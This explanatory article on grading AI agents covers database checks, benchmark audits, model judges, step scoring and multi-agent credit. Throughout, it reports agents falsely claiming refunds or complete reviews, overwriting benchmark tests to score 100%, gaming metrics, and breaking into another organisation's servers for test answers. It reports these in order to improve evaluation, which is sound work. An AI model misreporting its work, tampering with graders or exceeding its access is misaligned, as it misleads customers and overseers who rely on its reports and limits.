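An agent usually ends a run with a message such as "Your refund of 90 dollars has been processed," which can be clear and polite but false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The agent ended by claiming success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, or about one in ten of all runs in those two domains. In one example, an agent announces a refund of 686 dollars to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it.

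These figures may be somewhat too high. Advani found the claims by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "all set", so an agent that did what it said but got another part of the task wrong would also count. In the telecom tasks, the share was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks can check the phone, which makes a false claim easier to expose. This may explain the lower share, but Advani cautions that more environments of this kind are needed to confirm it.

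Model judges that read the whole transcript didn't reliably detect false successes. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts and measured how often a judge found a false success more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would give 50%, and no combination of model and prompt got above 65%, even with the task's full specification in the prompt. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. Some were older models, such as GPT-4o, so current judges may do better.

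Newer agents still overstate their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't look at every file, even though seeing one line counted as looking at a file. The agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete in 52.8% of these runs, and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%.

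An outcome check grades an agent by what it changed. The evaluator resets the environment to a known starting state, lets the agent work, and then runs a program to inspect the resulting state. Depending on the task, the program may inspect a database, a piece of software, or a computer's files and settings.

### Comparing databases

τ-bench produces the correct database for its comparison by running a list of correct tool calls, the task's answer key. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this kind of grading final-state evaluation. The agent may look things up in any order or ask extra questions, because only the final state counts.

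For the headphones, the database starts with a 90-dollar order from twelve days ago, no refund and an open support ticket. The correct calls add one 90-dollar refund and close the ticket. Everything else, including the customer's other orders, should stay the same. A simple check might look only for a 90-dollar refund on the right order. The table shows how that check and a full comparison would grade five runs.

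| What the agent does | Search for a 90-dollar refund | Full comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Issues the refund and closes the ticket | Pass | Pass |
| Claims to have issued the refund but never calls the tool | Fail | Fail |
| Issues the refund twice and closes the ticket | Pass | Fail |
| Issues the refund, closes the ticket and cancels another order | Pass | Fail |
| Issues the refund and closes the ticket, but words the reason for the return differently from the answer key | Pass | Fail |

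The full comparison catches the double refund and the cancelled order, but it also wrongly fails the last run over the wording of the reason, which doesn't matter. The developer has to leave out fields that can differ between correct runs, such as free-text notes, timestamps and randomly generated refund numbers.

Another option is to check only the facts that matter. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for telecom support, where the agent and the customer both have tools. Its tasks are built from small problems, each with three kinds of function. An initialization function creates the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode on the customer's simulated phone. A solution function switches it off, and an assertion function checks that the phone has service. The agent passes if every assertion holds at the end. This check accepts any route to a working phone, so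 it is less likely than a full comparison to reject a valid solution, but more likely to miss damage elsewhere, such as an unrequested change to the customer's plan.

*τ³-Bench* (2026), the latest version of the benchmark from the company Sierra, adds a bank with 698 internal documents. To handle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit. The grader checks the database for these changes and does not score how convincing the conversation sounds. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, and on only 40% when Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed.

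A shop has no answer key for live conversations, but it can still compare every refund that the assistant announces with its payment records.

### Running tests and inspecting files

The outcome of a coding task is usually checked with a set of tests. SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The agent gets the description of an issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

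Suppose the shop's refund function wrongly refuses requests on day 30. A test for day 30 fails before the repair and should pass after it. Regression tests check that the function accepts requests on day 12 and refuses them on day 31. These tests already pass and should still pass after the repair. An agent that deletes the time limit will pass the test for day 30 but fail the one for day 31.

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and their results can end up almost anywhere on the machine. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks for such agents, each with a configuration that sets the starting state and its own script that checks the result. According to Anthropic, these scripts inspect files, application settings, database contents and properties of on-screen elements. If the shop asked an agent to enter the headphones refund in a spreadsheet, a script could open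 the saved file and read the cell. A screenshot would be weaker evidence, because the agent might have typed the number without saving the file.

### Correct work that fails the check

Claude Opus 4.5 failed one τ²-bench task by finding a solution that the benchmark's designers had not expected. An airline customer wanted to move a basic-economy booking by two days. The policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights, so the correct response in the answer key was to refuse. But the policy also lets basic-economy passengers change cabin, and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model upgraded the cabin first and then moved the flights. This cost more, but it got the customer the change they wanted within the policy.

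Whether the run should have failed depends on what the airline meant by its policy. Anthropic considers the solution legitimate but notes that finding a way around a constraint could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The model's system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, reports that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification. An evaluator who wants to permit the upgrade can add the resulting final state to the answer key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend including every state there that a successful run could reach.

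Some answer keys are wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists faulty airline tasks in the original τ-bench, including some whose keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy prohibited it from cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would fail.

Tests for code can be too strict in similar ways. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

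In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one test file imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three.

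OpenAI picked problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. An agent that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But some models had seen the answers, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some original problems or repairs. When scores are this high, a higher score may come from better memory of published code instead of better programming, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

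OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by engineers, five to a task, counted 249, which puts the broken share at 27% to 34%. Not all of the broken tasks were unsolvable, since some had tests that were too weak. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the unsolvable share at 15% to 24%. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so broken tasks could account for much of their remaining failures, as grading faults had on CORE-Bench.

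A check that was once correct can also stop working. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. The scripts searched for page elements that no longer existed, and these failures lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Terminal-Bench (2026) is a benchmark of technical tasks on a command line. Its developers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026. Nine depended on outside software or data that had changed, and eight didn't provide enough computing resources for at least one valid approach. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher after the repairs.

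### Bad work that passes the check

Suppose another customer wants a refund for a 120-dollar speaker, which is above the shop's limit. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database may be the same as the initial one. If so, a database check will pass an agent that crashes before it reads the request.

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were deliberately impossible in this way. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses would score 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The shop can avoid this by requiring the assistant to record its refusal and the reason in the support ticket, so that a correct refusal also changes the database. It should also report separate scores for refusals and refunds, since an agent that refuses everybody would do well on refusals and badly on refunds.

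Other checks look for a sign of success that an agent can produce without succeeding. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark counted the attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised measured performance by 32.5%. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

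These examples come from a wider 2025 audit, in which Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks that companies cite when they release models. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, meaning that passing the check did not reliably show that the agent had succeeded. Seven had flaws in task validity, meaning that an agent could succeed without the ability under test, or fail despite having it. Sierra has since corrected many τ-bench tasks.

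Code can also pass its tests and still not be good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. The evaluation nonprofit METR studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

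The maintainers rejected some changes because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. They rejected others for poor code quality, which the tests weren't designed to measure. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR therefore presents the gap as a warning against treating benchmark scores as a measure of real-world usefulness, not as evidence of a limit on what the models can do.

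METR and OpenAI checked different things when they studied whether SWE-bench Verified rejects good work. METR's maintainers looked at changes agents had written that had failed the tests, and asked whether they would merge them. They found a valid change for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a problem would treat correct solutions unfairly, and found faulty tests or descriptions in most of the problems they audited. These findings can both be right, because an agent can write a bad repair for a problem that also has a bad test. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be several times higher than 1 in 27.

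### Testing the check before the agent

An evaluator can find many of these faults before running any agent. The first step is to check the environment for leftovers from an earlier run, which can change the result. If the database still contains yesterday's refund for the headphones, a check that only looks for a refund will pass an agent that does nothing, and a comparison of the whole database will fail an agent that correctly issues one. KernelBench once left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where the programs under test could read them.

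The evaluation also needs to keep the agent away from the grader. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, stored its tests where an agent could overwrite them, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve published machine-learning methods, runs each task in its own container, a sealed-off software environment. It hides the final test data from the agent and has a separate evaluator calculate the score.

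The next step is to prepare a reference solution, a known correct result that should pass every grader. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the check is wrong. Anthropic describes tasks in a METR benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. A reference solution with exactly the stated score would have exposed the mistake. Barres and colleagues automated this step for their telecom tasks. Their program creates the fault, applies the solution and checks that every assertion holds. It also checks that the task doesn't count as solved until the whole solution has been applied.

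A reference solution can't show that a check is too lenient, so the evaluator also needs wrong results that should fail. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested benchmark graders with reference solutions, empty runs and near misses, such as a run without its last change to the database. For some benchmarks, it also deleted one grader rule at a time and checked whether any test case's verdict changed. If no verdict changes, the test cases can't show whether that rule works. To test its check for the headphones refund, the shop could use a correct refund, an empty run, a run that closes the ticket without a refund, and a double refund. It should add a second correct run that words the reason for the return differently, to find out whether the check accepts only one wording.

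Zhang and colleagues developed these tests because they wanted coding agents to write the graders. With GLM-5.2, their best set-up reached a kappa of 0.79 with the official verdicts on τ²-bench, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. When the agents produced a working grader, it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. A team could therefore have a model draft its checks, but should test them on several different correct runs before trusting a failing grade.

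### Partial credit

Under a single pass-or-fail grade, an agent that almost finishes a task fails just like one that never starts. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Similarly, ToolSandbox, another benchmark for agents that talk to simulated users, scores intermediate and final milestones and checks for forbidden events, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

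Giving points for records that should stay the same can inflate an agent's score. Suppose the shop checks ten records. Two should change (the refund and the ticket) and eight should stay the same. If each correct record earns a point, an agent that does nothing scores 80%. An agent that issues the refund, closes the ticket and wrongly cancels another order scores 90%, despite the harm to the customer. The shop would do better to give points only for the two required changes, and no points if the agent changes anything it shouldn't.

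Partial credit is most useful to developers, because it shows whether a new version gets further through the task. It is a weaker measure of how customers fare, since verifying a customer's identity doesn't get them the money. The shop should therefore also report the share of fully correct runs.

### When no program can check the result

Some tasks have no final state that a program can compare with an answer key. If the shop asks an agent for a report on why customers return headphones, many different reports could be good. For research reports, Anthropic suggests checking separately whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. A program can still check any part with a definite answer, such as the number of headphones returned last month. A model judge can grade much of the rest, but Anthropic advises frequently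 comparing its grades with experts' grades, because even experts may disagree about whether a report is complete.

Grading design work can be divided in a similar way. If an agent designs a new returns page, a program can test whether the form loads and submits a request. The company Bolt, for example, uses AI agents to operate the apps its own agent builds. A judge with a rubric or, better, people who use the page can assess whether it is attractive and easy to understand. For work with high stakes, human review may have to replace the automatic check. OpenAI does this in GDPval, a set of professional tasks written by experts in each field, where trained reviewers grade each result as a whole.

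Other tasks have no perfect answer, but a program can measure how good the result is. If an agent builds a model to predict which orders customers will return, the shop can test the model's predictions on orders the agent has never seen and compare the error with the current method's. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent may find a way to raise such a score without doing the task well. *Automating ML for Science* therefore has another agent read the transcript of every run for signs of this, after comparing that agent's judgments with people's.

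## Grading one agent by the steps it took

If the headphones refund is missing from the database at the end of a run, an outcome check fails the run without showing why. The agent may have misread the policy, failed to find the order, or given up after the refund tool returned an error. Each problem needs a different fix, and an engineer has to read the transcript to find out which one occurred.

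A correct result can also hide harm done along the way. Suppose the agent opens two other customers' records before it finds the right one, then refunds the headphones properly. Reading a record changes nothing in the database, so the run passes despite the breach of privacy. In one benchmark task from *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent must delete every item with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. To do this safely, it should first show the user the matching items and ask for confirmation. If it deletes the right items without asking, the final list is the same as if it had asked.

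Finally, the agent may have cheated, for example by finding the expected answer in a leftover file. An outcome check would pass this run, even though the run is no evidence that the agent could do the task without the file.

### Comparing tool calls with a reference

The simplest way to grade an agent's steps is to write down a correct sequence of tool calls and have a program compare the agent's calls with it. For the headphones refund, the correct sequence might be to verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy, issue the refund and close the ticket.

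An agent that reads the policy before it looks up the order would fail this comparison, even though the customer gets the same refund. If the shop only requires the first three steps to come before the refund, there are six valid sequences, and the reference contains only one of them. An agent would also fail exact matching if it repeated a lookup after a time-out, or if it skipped the order lookup because the identity tool had already returned the customer's orders.

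Ignoring the order of the calls solves part of the problem, but it also passes an agent that issues the refund before verifying the customer's identity. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, consider it prohibitively expensive to list every valid path, and they found valid alternatives to the single reference path that one benchmark gives for each request. Exact matching makes sense mainly when the procedure is fixed, as when the law prescribes a sequence of checks.

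### Requiring only certain calls or states

A developer can instead write rules for the few steps that matter and leave the agent free to choose the rest. The shop could require that the identity check succeeds before any refund, that the agent issues exactly one refund of no more than 100 dollars, and that it opens no other customer's records. A program can check all of this from the tool calls and their results. The results are necessary because an identity check that returned an error doesn't count.

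The developer also has to decide how much a broken rule should cost. Wu and colleagues use this formula:

task score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion and robustness range from 0 to 1, and robustness measures how well the agent recovers from tool errors. Safety is either 0 or 1, so an agent that deletes the to-do items without confirmation scores zero however well it does otherwise.

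Rules of this kind catch only the problems the developer thought of. The fact that an agent made a required call is also weak evidence that it used what it found, since it can open the refund policy and then ignore it.

### Dividing the task into subgoals

Subgoals are intermediate results that the agent has to reach, such as finding the order or establishing that it qualifies for a refund. A grader can use them to measure how far a failed run got. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents that operate a Linux desktop. The benchmark, released in September, has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, or about nine per task. In one task, the agent has to create a workbook of financial data, add totals, insert a chart, and then use the results in a report and a presentation. A language model drafted the subgoals, and people checked and corrected them. Each subgoal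 depends on earlier ones, so an agent that fails at the first doesn't reach the later ones.

To find out whether a model judge could grade the subgoals, Wang and colleagues first had people label transcripts. For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the step targeted and whether that subgoal was feasible. Some weren't, for example because a menu lacked the necessary option. If the subgoal was feasible, the annotator also recorded whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. This took 5 to 20 hours per task and produced 67,264 labels. A reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's work, which gives a human standard for the judge.

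The judge read each transcript in a single request, which could include hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of that size, so the results cover one family of judges. The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
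| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The scores are macro-F1, out of 100. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of real positives it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Wang and colleagues scored each question only where the judge had answered the previous one correctly, so that one mistake would not count several times.

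The judge nearly matched the second person on targets and completion, but it called steps feasible far too often. People answered "not feasible" in 15.3% of cases and the judge did so in 5.1%. The same model did so in 9.7% of cases with its reasoning switched off, so reasoning made the problem worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than targets and completion. A missing option may be in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened, and a step that adds a function but introduces a bug could count as progress or not. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two people agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them on the same steps. A judge with this weakness might blame a shop's agent for a missing refund when the refund tool was broken.

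The benchmark's main score mostly avoids the problem. It is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that people had labeled feasible. The judge only has to decide which subgoals the agent completed, and it agreed with people on 94.1% of them, compared with 95.6% for the second person. Judging the whole set cost about $250, or 82 cents per task. The much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reached 91.2% agreement for about 5 cents per task.

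Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest main score, at 77.7%. The open-weight model MiniMax M3 scored 28.9%, although it scores 75.2% on the original OSWorld. One reason may be that only 39% of its clicks were labeled as making progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. In many transcripts it tried to press a button and missed. The progress labels are less reliable, but the gap is probably too large for the judge's errors to explain. There were also wasted steps in successful runs. In one, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 irrelevant steps.

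### A judge that reads the transcript

A model judge can also grade a transcript without a list of subgoals. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of such judges, using about 1,300 transcripts of web agents that experts had reviewed as whole runs for success and side effects. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 individual steps in 1,000 transcripts, a quarter of which came from τ²-bench. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little. The neutral label keeps the judge from penalizing sensible exploration, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be broken.

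Under these rules, every step that depends on an earlier mistake gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake. Suppose the refund agent misreads the order date as 42 days ago, refuses the refund and closes the ticket. The refusal follows logically from the wrong date, but it still gets −1, and so does closing the ticket.

The best of 20 judge models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the human step labels, while two people agreed on 89.1%. Engineers usually want to know the first error, but the judge correctly identified it, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. Finding the first error is even harder when several agents share a run. The judges tended to give too many positive labels and had particular trouble with neutral steps.

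The share of good steps is a poor way to compare agents. The smallest agent in the study, Qwen3 4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up early on hard tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes. Even in successful τ²-bench runs, people labelled 8% of the steps as wrong or harmful.

Wu and colleagues use finer scores. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rates each turn from 0 to 1 on four qualities and combines them:

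turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

Here g is how well the turn serves the goal, e is efficiency, i is the use of available information and v is the checking of results. The process score is the average over all turns. A run counts as a reliable pass only if its process score is at least 0.60 and its task score is at least 0.75. Wu and colleagues call correct results with low process scores "lucky passes" and report that the double threshold filtered out 21.2% of passes as lucky.

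Some of these runs may not have been lucky. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered a question about the volume of a bag for carrying fish, but opened one irrelevant page on the way. That turn scored 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10), or 0.066, and lowered the average for the six turns from about 0.78 to 0.66. A second such turn would have lowered it to 0.58 and failed the run. Two irrelevant page views might matter to someone paying for the agent's time, but they are weak evidence that it found the answer by chance.

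Long transcripts are hard for judges to follow, so Kim and colleagues give the judge a compact list of the agent's tool calls, each with its input and result. After the run, the judge picks the entries that the final answer needs, and the agent's efficiency is their share of the total. If an agent makes five lookups and needs four, its efficiency is 0.8. The researchers tested the method on transcripts in which they had planted unnecessary steps. The list raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at finding these steps from 81% to 94% on one data set, but only from 84% to 86% on another. In customer service, a judge might wrongly count the identity check as waste, because the agent doesn't need the customer's identity to work out that the refund is 90 dollars.

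Judging pieces of a transcript separately can make a judge too lenient. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and compared two ways of judging the same 128 runs. One judge read each run as a whole. The other looked at each screenshot separately and accepted a criterion if any screenshot seemed to satisfy it. Of 1,094 criteria, the first judge wrongly accepted 79 and the second 188.

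### A judge that can inspect the environment

A judge that reads only a transcript has to rely on what the transcript contains, and Advani's results on false claims of success show that this can fail badly. Some developers therefore give the judge its own tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using tools to collect evidence, for example by running code or opening files, and using them to verify a specific claim with a search engine, a calculation or a theorem prover. The shop's judge could look up the payment record to see whether the 90 dollars had left the account.

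*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 516 transcripts from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program repeats the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge can then inspect. With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4. DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3, slightly above the 75.1 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools.

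The gains varied widely. GPT-5 mini improved from 45 to 76 on presentation slides, where a transcript of clicks and keystrokes shows little about how the slide turned out. On databases it improved only from 65.5 to 67.3. The database transcripts are split about evenly between successes and failures, so a judge that passed every run would score about 67, nearly the same as GPT-5 mini with tools.

Letting the judge take more turns with its tools raised its scores, but more reasoning didn't reliably do so. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high. A judge with tools has to choose what to inspect, and it can choose wrongly. When the developer knows in advance what to check, as with the refund, a database query is enough. A judge with tools makes more sense when each task needs a different check. The judge should have read-only access or work on a copy, so it can't change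 what it is grading.

### Why agreement may not carry over

Developers usually justify a judge by showing that it agrees with people on a sample of the developers' own transcripts. The table lists four such tests. Their percentages and kappas are not directly comparable, because giving a step one of three labels is a different task from passing or failing a whole run.

| Study | Sample labelled by people | Judge | Judge and people | Between people |
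|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2,814 subgoals | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Fan and colleagues | 8,509 steps | Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 89.1%, κ = 0.77 |
| Jang and colleagues | 128 runs | GPT-5.4 Mini | 89%, κ = 0.77 | One rater per run |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 turns, four scores each | Claude Opus 4.8 | κ = 0.85 | κ = 0.87 |

These figures can fall when the agent changes. All 128 runs in the iOSWorld sample came from Claude Opus 4.6. When Jang and colleagues added 32 runs each by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, kappa fell to 0.49 and 0.60, and the rate of disagreement doubled, from 14 runs in 128 to 14 in 64. The new samples are small, and their human labellers had not gone through the same calibration, so part of the drop may come from their labels. Still, a shop that replaces the model behind its assistant can't assume that its judge will remain as accurate.

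A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is judging. In Fan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 with reasoning was the best judge at finding the first error in runs that answered questions from Wikipedia, scoring 73.2%, but it scored 44.4% on runs with many rounds of tool calls. The iOSWorld judge made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but it disagreed with people on 15% of the criteria about what the agent reported. An average over many easy criteria can therefore overstate how well a judge handles the difficult ones.

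Sometimes the validation tests less than its result suggests. The people who checked ClawTrack's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, used the same rubrics as the judge, which had itself generated most of them from examples by experts. The high kappa shows that people and the judge apply a rubric in the same way, but not that the rubric rewards the right behaviour. The sample also came from only 25 of the benchmark's 320 tasks. Wang and colleagues had a far larger sample, but they tried many designs before choosing their judge. If they compared those designs on the same labels they used for the final scores, those scores are probably somewhat too high.

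Even a larger model needs to be checked as a judge. The full GPT-5.4 was the worst of six judges on the iOSWorld runs, with a kappa of 0.51. It passed 20% of them, while people passed 35%. The shop would do better to label a sample of its own transcripts, with enough failed runs to show what the judge misses, and to repeat this whenever it changes the agent or the judge.

### Result or progress

Anthropic's guide advises developers to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't think of, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when moving a basic-economy flight. Wang and colleagues argue for grading progress, because a final check can't distinguish an early failure from a late one, and this matters more as tasks grow to hundreds of steps. They also expect stronger agents to get better at reaching the right result by illegitimate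 means, and cite an OpenAI security incident in which agents broke into another organisation's servers to get the answers to a test.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic objects mainly to prescribed sequences of tool calls, and its own example of a support test requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. Wang and colleagues grade the states an agent reaches, which leaves it some freedom in how to reach them, and they present their method as a complement to outcome checks. But subgoals can also be too narrow. Each subgoal in OSWorld-Pro names an application, so an agent that creates a correct workbook with a script might get no credit. Checking subgoals doesn't necessarily reveal cheating either, since an agent with a stolen answer could still complete them all.

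Results matter most when a shop is deciding whether an assistant is ready for customers, though steps that matter in themselves, such as identity checks, need their own pass-or-fail rules. Progress scores are more useful for comparing agents on long tasks that few of them finish, and for finding out what to repair.

Step grades can also help select training examples. Wu and colleagues trained language models on 5,000 transcripts with correct results, chosen either at random or by process score. The largest model's average task score was 0.55 with random selection and 0.64 with selection by process score. The task score doesn't include the process score, so the model had learned more than how to get high process scores.

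For the refund assistant, the shop could pass or fail each run based on the database and a few fixed rules, and use a judge's step labels only to guide engineers through the failures. A wrong label would then waste a few minutes of an engineer's time but wouldn't change the assistant's score.

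## Measuring how well agents work together

Suppose the shop divides its refund assistant into three agents. A triage agent talks to the customer and finds the order, a policy agent decides whether the shop owes a refund, and a payment agent issues it. The customer with the headphones has cancelled the card used for the purchase and asks for store credit. The triage agent passes the whole request to the policy agent, which checks the date and the price, then tells the payment agent, "Eligible, refund 90 dollars." The payment agent refunds the cancelled card. If the outcome check looks for one 90-dollar refund and a closed ticket, the run passes even though the policy agent left out the request for store credit.

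The developer can extend the check to cover the form of the refund, but can't foresee every request. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) describes a similar loss in software deployment. One agent passes on the name of a verified software image, a second names a different image, and a third writes a complete and valid configuration that leaves out the verified image.

A joint success rate also doesn't show which agents did the work. If the triage agent has access to the refund tool, it may handle the whole request while the other two do nothing. The customer gets the right refund, but the run hasn't tested the handovers, which the system will need once the shop takes the refund tool away from the triage agent. Testing each agent alone doesn't show how well they work together either. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone can do much worse on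 simple tasks that require teamwork.

### Comparing a team with one agent

One way to measure how much performance agents lose by working together is to give the same task to a single agent that has all the information. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) defines the tax as the difference in success between that agent and a pair of agents that each see only part of the information. Its tasks are trivial for the single agent, so most of the difference should come from coordination.

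Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, make a similar comparison with up to 100 agents. They split the data for a computing problem evenly among the agents, which have to exchange messages until each can submit the answer to the whole problem. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. The loss is a share of the single agent's success:

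relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

On the hardest tasks, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time alone and 41% of the time when two copies split the data, a relative drop of 49%. On the easiest tasks, the relative drop with two agents was only 15%. The amount of data grew with the number of agents. With enough data for 50 agents, a single agent solved 27% of the hardest tasks, and the team of 50 solved none. Across all 1,620 experiments, the best of three open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time.

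Teams sometimes do better than a single agent. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game where each agent has its own skills and equipment. Teams running Gemini 3 Flash solved 52.0% of the tasks. A single agent with everyone's skills and equipment solved 28.6%, perhaps because it could take only one action per round, and teams that couldn't send messages solved 22.9%. These last two figures appear to come from a subset of 35 tasks, on which teams that could send messages solved 54.3%. Developers who run all three versions can find out whether they need several agents and whether the agents' messages help.

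### Credit for milestones

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, measure what each agent contributed. Their teams write research proposals, build structures in Minecraft or look for database faults, and each task has a list of milestones. A language model follows the run and records which agents contributed to each milestone. If agent j contributed to nⱼ of M milestones, its score is nⱼ / M. The team's score is the average over its N agents:

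KPI = (1/N) Σ nⱼ / M

KPI stands for key performance indicator. The table applies the formula to a refund with four milestones, first with the work divided as the shop intended and then with the triage agent doing everything.

| Milestone | Work divided | One agent does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order | Triage | Triage |
| Decide that the refund is allowed | Policy | Triage |
| Issue the refund | Payment | Triage |
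| Tell the customer | Triage | Triage |
| **Triage, policy and payment scores** | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **Team score** | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The team score is the same because the formula adds up the credits regardless of which agent earned them. Duplicated work can even raise the score. If the policy agent also looked up the order and got credit for it, the first team's score would rise to 0.42. The individual scores are more informative because 1, 0 and 0 show that two agents contributed nothing.

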